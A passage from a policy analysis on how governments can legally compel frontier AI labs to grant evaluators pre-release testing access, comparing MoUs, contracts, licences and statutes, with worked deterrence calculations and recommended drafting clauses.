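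Neither agreement defines source code. Weights are produced by training rather than written by people, so they probably fall outside the term, although no trade panel has decided this. Black-box testing reveals no source code. The clauses matter more for demands to see the programs that train or run a model.

| | US–Mexico–Canada | EU–UK |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for regulators | A specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure | Rules protecting the public safety of users online, with similar safeguards; also courts and competition authorities |
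| Security exception | Whatever a country considers necessary for its essential security | A narrower list, including arms and emergencies in international relations |
| Likely difficulty for AI testing | Whether routine testing of every model counts as "specific" | Whether weapons and network attacks concern "users online" |

A regulator can reduce the difficulty under the American agreement by issuing a separate order for each model and giving reasons for each. Under the European agreement, it may have to rely on the general exceptions for measures necessary to protect public security or human life, so it should record why less intrusive access would not have been enough.

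Under each agreement, a government has to protect only companies from the other member countries. An American lab could not use either agreement to challenge a British testing law, and it could not use the North American one against its own government. Under the other agreement, a British company that owned a model's source code could object to a demand from the European Commission, and a French lab could object to one from the British government. Companies generally cannot enforce these agreements in court, so they have to persuade their government to bring a dispute.

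### Reaching a lab in another country

A government can legislate about a company abroad but cannot send inspectors there without permission. It also cannot expect help collecting a fine, because English and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. It therefore needs something within its own territory that it can enforce the law against.

One option is to require foreign labs to appoint a local representative, as Article 54 of the EU AI Act does for most non-EU providers before they put a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office, so the lab cannot claim it never received a demand. But the representative may be a law firm with no control over the model.

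A government has more leverage over a lab with local assets. Several American labs have offices and paying customers in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. A court can order a local subsidiary to pay or to produce what it holds, but the weights may belong to the American parent. The remaining option is to exclude the lab from the market, which a government can enforce against local customers and cloud companies, as Britain did with Huawei's equipment.

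Whether a British agency can demand documents held abroad depends on the wording of its statute. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office handed a demand for documents to an executive of KBR, an American engineering company, who had come to London for a meeting. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the office's statute did not reach documents held abroad by a foreign company with no business of its own in Britain, even though it had British subsidiaries. The Court of Appeal later let the Competition and Markets Authority, acting under a different statute, demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen. The Act should therefore apply expressly to models and records held anywhere, if the lab or its group supplies the British market or plans to.

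### When the host state forbids access

A lab may claim that its own government has forbidden it to cooperate. A request like the one the White House reportedly made in September gives the lab no legal excuse, but an order backed by criminal penalties creates a real conflict. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June was such an order, even if lawyers doubt that the export statute authorised it.

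In cases about documents, courts have not treated a foreign ban on disclosure as an automatic defence. In a 1987 case involving a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from ordering it. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal upheld an order for an Iranian bank to disclose customer records despite the risk of prosecution in Iran. But courts may soften the penalty for failing to comply. In 1958 the US Supreme Court decided that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's claim because it failed to produce bank records, since the company had tried in good faith to produce them and Swiss law had prevented it.

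If a British or European court took the same approach to a model, it might well uphold the demand, but the lab might still not hand over the model. The lab's executives, engineers and servers are mostly in the United States, and its staff would obey a US order against sharing the model if breaking it could send them to prison. Foreign drafters may not know in advance whether such an order exists. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) lists as uncertain whether the White House framework stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

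A statute can separate the fine from the ban on release. It could excuse a lab from the fine if the lab produced the foreign order, applied for any licence it needed and offered whatever access remained lawful. The ban would stay in place until the evaluator had tested the model. This would avoid fining the lab for obeying its own government, while giving it a commercial reason to lobby Washington for permission to provide access.

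Only an agreement between Britain and the United States can remove the conflict, and the two governments have made one for a similar problem. American law used to stop technology companies from giving the contents of customers' messages directly to British police. The agreement, in force since October 2022, lifts that barrier for investigations of serious crime, with conditions on how each side uses the data. It does not cover AI models, but a comparable agreement could let labs give AISI a model at the same time as CAISI.

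## Choosing and drafting an instrument that holds when incentives change

A lab has a commercial reason to refuse a test when it would gain more by refusing than it expects to lose. Refusing can cost it a penalty, a permission it needs, or the goodwill of officials, customers and staff. In symbols, refusal pays when

G > pF + qL + R

G is the gain from refusing. F is the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it. L is the cost of losing a permission and q the chance of losing it. R is the value of the lost goodwill. The formula helps a drafter see which terms of an instrument will stop working when a lab's circumstances change. It cannot predict every decision, because managers also act on principle, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War.

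### What two weeks are worth

Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and expects a new model to add 20 per cent, or $12 billion a year. Each day of sales would bring in about $33 million. If the lab cut off an evaluator's access halfway through a test of 20 working days, it could release the model 14 days early and gain about $460 million in revenue.

| Penalty | Cost to the lab | Chance of paying that would deter refusal |
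|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million, about nine minutes of revenue | Does not deter even if certain |
| $1 million a day for 14 days | $14 million | Does not deter even if certain |
| $10 million a day for 14 days | $140 million | Does not deter even if certain |
| 3% of last year's turnover of $15 billion | $450 million | Does not deter even if certain |
| 3% of this year's turnover of $60 billion | $1.8 billion | Above about 26% |

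The two daily rates are the maximum penalties in the FRONTIER Act, the bill pending in the House, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The higher rate is for breaking an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model. The lower rate is for breaching most other duties, including the requirement that the largest developers open their records to a licensed private verifier. Both rates apply per violation, but even at the higher rate the government would have to prove four separate violations a day for the fines to exceed the lab's gain. Wilfully breaking an emergency order would also be a crime, and executives may fear prosecution more than a fine on the company.

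A fine set as a percentage of turnover works much better, provided it uses the right year's turnover. This lab's revenue has quadrupled, so a fine based on last year's turnover leaves it $10 million better off. The EU AI Act also uses the preceding financial year. A drafter can avoid the problem by applying the percentage to turnover in the year before the breach or the year before the decision, whichever is higher.

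These figures count revenue, not costs. If half of the extra revenue went to computing power, the gain would be $230 million, and a 13 per cent chance of the $1.8 billion fine would be enough to deter. But the gain would be larger if customers who came early stayed for years.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data-protection law. In its illustration, complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a fine and lost reputation would cost 3.5 billion. A 3 per cent chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is therefore enough to make complying worthwhile. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. An open refusal is obvious to an evaluator, so p then depends on whether the authority will act and win in court. Detection matters when a lab pretends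 to comply, for example by supplying a weaker version of the model.

A ban on release until the test is complete reduces G itself, because a lab that obeys the ban gains nothing by refusing the test. But a national ban covers only one market. If a country provides 5 per cent of this lab's revenue, excluding all the lab's models costs the lab about $8 million a day, so the exclusion would have to last 56 days to cancel a gain of $460 million. In a market that provides 20 per cent of revenue, 14 days would be enough.

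An MoU carries no penalty and gives the lab no permission it could lose, so the lost goodwill would have to be worth more than $460 million. Goodwill has commercial value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took an interest in the practice once they heard this. He has an obvious interest in that account, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Customers may care too. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build on a lab's model bear some of the cost when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. But few customers know whether an evaluator had 20 days or five. A government can increase the goodwill a lab loses by refusing if it publishes the dates on which it asked for each model and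 received it.

### Four instruments under pressure

The comparison below assumes a competently drafted version of each instrument. Under the MoU, the developer promises 20 working days of testing before release. The contract is worth $100 million a year and lets the government withhold 20 per cent of the fees if the developer refuses access. The licence forbids each release until the evaluator has had 20 working days to test the model. The statute gives officials a right to test, a power to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of current turnover, and a discretionary power to stop a release, much as in the EU.

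| What changes | MoU | Contract | Licence | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to release | Fails; the lab postpones the test | Usually fails; the fees are too small | Holds | Holds if officials act before launch or a fine is likely |
| The lab expects a bad result | Fails, or the lab narrows the test | Weakens; the lab can give up the contract | Holds, but the lab may supply a weaker version | Weakens; refusal is worth more |
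| Investors press for speed | Weakens gradually | Weakens at renewal | Holds, with more lobbying for exemptions | Holds if managers expect a prompt penalty |
| The host state objects | Fails | Fails; the lab may have a legal excuse | No access, but the model stays off the market | No access; officials can still exclude the model |
| The government loses interest | Lapses unnoticed | The buyer waives the clause | Stalls releases or lets them through untested | The power goes unused |
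| The government abuses its leverage | The lab can leave, but officials may have other powers over it | Officials threaten to cancel | Most dangerous; officials can hold up every new model | Depends on the grounds for action and the courts |

If a rival launches first, a two-week delay can cost a lab far more than two weeks of sales. If coming second cost the invented lab 1 per cent of its revenue for a year, it would lose another $600 million. The gain from refusing would rise to $1.06 billion, and the $1.8 billion fine would deter the lab only if it thought it had at least a 59 per cent chance of paying. Neither withholding $20 million under the contract nor cancelling it would make a difference. Amodei (2026) himself warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. A licence or statute that covers every lab eases this pressure because the rival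 also has to wait for its own test. An MoU or contract binds only the lab that signed it. Even a general law doesn't ease the pressure from a rival that launches only in other countries.

**Fear of a bad result** adds the expected cost of failing to the cost of waiting. Suppose the lab sees a one-in-four chance that the test will lead to 60 days of repairs, which would cost it nearly $2 billion in lost sales. The expected loss is about $490 million. Refusing the test now gains the lab about $950 million, and the fine deters only above 53 per cent. A licence that depends on access alone reduces this fear, since the lab may release the model after the 20 days whatever the evaluator finds. Some fear will remain because the government may still use a separate power to stop a dangerous model. This gives the lab a reason to comply formally but supply a version that performs badly, so a licence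 needs a strict clause on model versions.

**Investors** usually act more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes labs racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic, then preparing to go public, was winning. A lab under that pressure may assign fewer engineers to support evaluators, describe more of its models as minor updates, and ask for shorter tests, without ever openly refusing one. Shareholders also discount distant penalties. At 10 per cent a year, a $1.8 billion fine due in two years is worth about $1.5 billion today, so the chance of a fine needed to deter a lab rises from 26 to 31 per cent. Managers can defend a compulsory test to shareholders more easily, as with Britain's medicines levy.

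**If the host state objects**, none of the four instruments will get another government access to the model, as the Mythos 5.1 case may illustrate. The licence and the statute still let that government keep an untested model out of its own market. The conflict does not arise if the host state itself wants the test.

The licence does worst on **the government's own conduct**. An agency can hold up every release unintentionally if it loses staff or interest, or deliberately if it has a grudge. The drafter can reduce both risks with deadlines, narrow grounds for action and quick access to a court.

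### The clauses in order

A drafter should settle the clauses roughly in the order below, because the notice period depends on which models need a test and which event ends the period. The wording suits a statute or a licence and, except for the ban on release, could also be used in an MoU or a contract.

| Clause | Core wording | Failure it prevents | Early warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The lab notifies every model above a low threshold; the evaluator chooses which to test | A lab treats a frontier model as out of scope | Several models fall just below the threshold, or a large jump in ability arrives as an "update" |
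| Notice period | No release until the evaluator has had 20 working days of working access | The test comes too late to matter | Each notice arrives closer to launch than the last |
| Model version | The lab identifies the version tested and certifies that it is the one released | The evaluator tests a different model | The same tests give different scores on launch day |
| Depth of access | Everything the lab's own staff can use, as far as the test requires | Trained refusals hide what the model can do | Evaluators meet limits that the lab's staff do not |
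| Security | Work on the lab's servers through temporary accounts | A leak, or the fear of one, ends access | New security objections appear just before each test |
| Handling of results | The evaluator decides what to publish after hearing the lab's objections | A serious finding stays hidden | Redactions grow, or publication stops |
| Consequence of refusal | Release is unlawful until access is complete; a daily fine applies after an unlawful release | The lab pays to skip the test | Extensions become routine and late access carries no penalty |
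| Review | A tribunal rules within five working days; the evaluator publishes yearly figures | Officials punish a lab or quietly stop testing | Similar models receive different treatment, or senior posts stay vacant |
| Expiry | The duty continues until the legislature votes on renewal; pending tests continue | The duty lapses just before a launch | A lab plans a launch for soon after the expiry date |

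### Trigger and notice

American bills usually define covered models by the computing power used to train them, and that measure already misses some leading models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The FRONTIER Act also counts the later stages of training, but that would not close the gap, because Anthropic's figure already includes those stages, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26.

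The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the threshold hard to correct. An official would review it at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but could only raise it, even though the threshold should fall if labs need less computing power to reach the same ability. Anthropic's June framework (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year, and might later add a threshold based on capability.

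Kaplan also considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that labs use it to set limits on their own progress. On its own, it would be a poor trigger for testing because it does not measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to write code and solve scientific problems.

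A two-step trigger would depend less on any one measure. The lab would send the evaluator a short notice, including the lab's own test results, for every model above a low threshold. The evaluator would then have five working days to say whether it wanted a full test. Notices take little work, so the threshold can be low. The evaluator could then catch a small but dangerous model without testing hundreds of harmless ones.

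Labs will look for gaps in any definition the legislature chooses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It argues that high compliance costs encourage companies to get around as much of the EU AI Act as they can, while heavy fines encourage them to keep to its letter. It cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. That sum is negligible for a frontier lab, but a delay costing $33 million a day gives it a much stronger reason to search for gaps.

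The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" may contain a loophole. It excludes giving a model to an outside party mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without some such exclusion, handing a model to an evaluator would count as a release. But a lab could describe a preview for hundreds of business customers as help with development. A drafter could limit the exclusion to named evaluators and to contractors who may not use the model for their own business.

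Leaving key terms for an agency to define later is also risky. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. A statute can avoid this gap by including a definition that applies until the agency adopts a better one.

The think tank made a related criticism of an OpenAI proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so developers would have to wait for testing to finish only if CAISI had enough staff to meet the deadline. But without a deadline, an understaffed evaluator could delay a harmless model indefinitely. One compromise is to allow a single extension of ten working days, require the agency head to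 publish the reasons for it, and let the evaluator bring in approved outside experts when it is short-staffed.

The count of days should begin only when access works. The European Commission's 2026 regulation treats documents as not received if they are "inoperable or unusable", and a drafter could apply the same rule to models. The regulation also lets a provider request more time if it asks before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

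Early notice also makes refusal less attractive. Evaluators could start on a nearly finished version while the lab completed its own checks, then spend the last few days confirming their results on the final one. If the test delayed the invented lab by only three days, refusing would gain it about $99 million, and a 6 per cent chance of the $1.8 billion fine would be enough to deter it. Starting earlier therefore deters refusal more than doubling the fine, which would lower the chance needed only from 26 to 13 per cent. The drafter would have to count the preliminary work toward the 20 days and reserve a minimum period for the final version.

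### What the lab hands over

A lab can identify a version of a model with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. If the lab registers the hash at the start of the test and again at release, an evaluator can see whether the weights are the same. The hash does not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, so the lab would have to list those separately. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the model answering its questions is the one with the registered hash. Examiners of Huawei's code struggled with much the same problem for a decade.

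Labs make small changes until release, and restarting a 20-day test for each one would be impractical, so the clause should specify which changes require retesting. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A lab could argue that extra training before release falls outside this definition because it changes the model rather than its deployment. A better clause would cover any further training and any weakening of safeguards, and give the evaluator three to five working days to repeat its main tests.

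Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need stable access to the model version they tested, even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. The lab should keep that version available for perhaps a year. This would also help an investigator check after an accident whether the test missed something.

The EU's employee standard is the most practical standard available for depth of access. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and by November the company had begun working with some. At least one leading lab therefore considers access on these terms workable, though it chose the terms itself and can change them. The drafter should also attach a schedule of minimum access, because a lab could otherwise reduce what evaluators see by restricting its own staff's access.

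Security deserves its own clause because labs' concerns about it are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and that one who works for several labs may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They suggest temporary accounts that close automatically, access limited to what each person's work requires, and records of who did what. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect sensitive access in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. The Commission checks an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert and can end the appointment if these fail.

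Those records can conflict with the evaluator's need to keep its tests secret. The Commission can have the logs switched off. Alternatively, an independent custodian could keep the logs and open them only if there were signs of a breach. The clause should also provide that a breach by one person ends only that person's access, so that a minor incident doesn't give a reluctant lab a reason to stop the whole evaluation.

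### Results and refusal

A developer's right to redact can keep much of the evidence behind an evaluation from the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

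Readers therefore knew what was missing, which is much better than silent editing, but they still could not check the reasoning. Anthropic's own June framework suggests a narrower rule, under which evaluators must protect confidential information such as trade secrets and model architecture but may generally publish anything else, including criticism of the lab's conduct during the review.

A statute should list the kinds of information a lab may ask to remove and let the evaluator decide each request. The Commission's procedure offers a timetable. Before disclosing something a company has called confidential, the Commission tells the company, which has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can still issue a reasoned decision to disclose, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. Some findings, such as a working method for attacking a power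 station, should stay secret whatever the lab wants. The evaluator can send those to the agencies that need them and publish only the level of concern.

Anthropic's framework usefully lists as a violation a case where the evaluator "did not have sufficient time and/or access", so an agency could act on a refusal without first proving that the model was dangerous. One possible remedy is to prohibit the developer from deploying "further covered models" until it has corrected the violation. That would pressure a lab with another model nearly ready, but the model it had already released untested would stay on sale except in extreme cases, so the ban should cover that model too.

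A fine is still useful against a lab that breaks the ban. It should apply for each day the untested model is on sale and exceed the daily gain by enough to offset the chance that the lab never pays. If the invented lab expected to avoid paying half the time, the fine would have to exceed $66 million a day. Since a regulator cannot know the gain exactly, the statute could set the fine as a share of the lab's total daily revenue. This lab takes in $164 million a day, so a fine of half of that would be enough.

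Tougher penalties may also slow the adoption of AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines raise spending on safety but reduce the profits from adopting AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, at the public's expense. A government could subsidize testing by paying for the computing power and extra staff that an evaluation needs. The invented lab would still lose $33 million for each day of delay, so a subsidy would help smaller labs most, since they may lack the engineers to support a test.

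### Review and expiry

Safeguards against abuse work best when they limit the grounds on which officials can act. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could respond only to listed violations, not to its own assessment of risk. Another would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. A third would require equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Anthropic has a clear interest in these safeguards because it would be subject to the rules, and two of its models were shut down by a letter near the end of the month the framework was published. But the safeguards would protect its competitors equally.

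The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first with a provisional order lasting 45 days and then with a final order lasting 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and Congress would receive each order and a report every six months. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That might have prevented a repeat of the export letter of June 2026, although an official could claim to be acting on other grounds.

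Those time limits suit an order based on danger, where the government has to keep proving its case. They would be a mistake for a ban based on refusal, because a lab could wait 45 days instead of giving access. The refusal ban should have no expiry date, since the lab can end its refusal at any time by giving access. It should end automatically once the evaluator has had its allotted days of access, even if the evaluator has not finished.

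The instrument should also guard against the government losing interest. The evaluator should have to publish each year how many models labs notified it of, how many it asked to test, how many days it received and how often a lab was late. CAISI's total of 40 evaluations would be much more informative alongside these figures. Whenever the evaluator chooses not to test a notified model, it should record why, so that a legislature or an auditor could later ask whether it had been short of staff or under political pressure.

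The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing programme would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A fixed end date prompts legislators to revisit rules written for today's models, but it also lets a lab's lobbyists end the programme by preventing a vote. The drafter can require a review after three years and a vote by the seventh, and keep the testing duty in force until that vote takes place. In an MoU or contract, a withdrawal period longer than the test has a similar effect.

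### An MoU over a statutory backstop

No single instrument works well under every change in the comparison. A government can keep the flexibility and candour of an MoU while backing it with a statutory duty.

The statute would set the minimum, such as 20 working days of access to the final version and a ban on release until those days have passed. The MoU would cover daily practice, including contacts, connections, test plans and early work on unfinished versions. A lab that gave at least the statutory minimum under its MoU would satisfy the law. Taking part might also bring benefits, such as a shorter test for minor updates.

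The backstop should take effect automatically, as Britain's pricing regulations did when two drug companies left the voluntary scheme. It should apply when a lab leaves the MoU or, while still in it, is more than three working days late in providing access. Otherwise a lab could stay in the MoU while providing less and less access, and the evaluator would have to either accept this or accuse a partner of bad faith. The evaluator would only certify the dates, and a separate regulator would enforce the duty.

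An unused power tends to weaken, because officials forget the procedure and labs come to doubt that anyone will use it. The regulator could run one test a year under its statutory powers, choosing the model at random. A cooperative lab would take no offence at being chosen this way, and both sides would learn whether the access order, the connection and the appeal process worked. If the regulator kept postponing the test, that would be an early sign that the power had weakened.

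Other combinations suit governments with different powers:

- An agency that cannot get a new law can pair its MoU with a purchasing clause and publish the dates of every request. These measures raise the cost of refusal a little, and they give the agency evidence to show a legislature later.
- A regulator can be given a power to accept a lab's voluntary promise and then enforce it, as Britain's financial regulator can. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise its recent voluntary steps over time. Such a power would let a regulator hold the company to them.
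- A government with a small market, such as Australia's, can combine acceptance of another country's tests with a rule that public bodies and essential services use only tested models. It needs an agreement on sharing results first.

The main combination would work as follows for the invented lab. The lab gives the evaluator its final model under the MoU. Ten working days later a rival announces a launch, and the lab withdraws from the MoU to release 14 days early. The statutory duty applies from the next morning. The ten days already used count toward it, but the evaluator must have ten more before release, so the lab cannot lawfully launch any sooner than if it had stayed in the MoU. If the lab cuts off the evaluator's access while its lawyers argue, the count stops, and each day of delay costs the lab $33 million.
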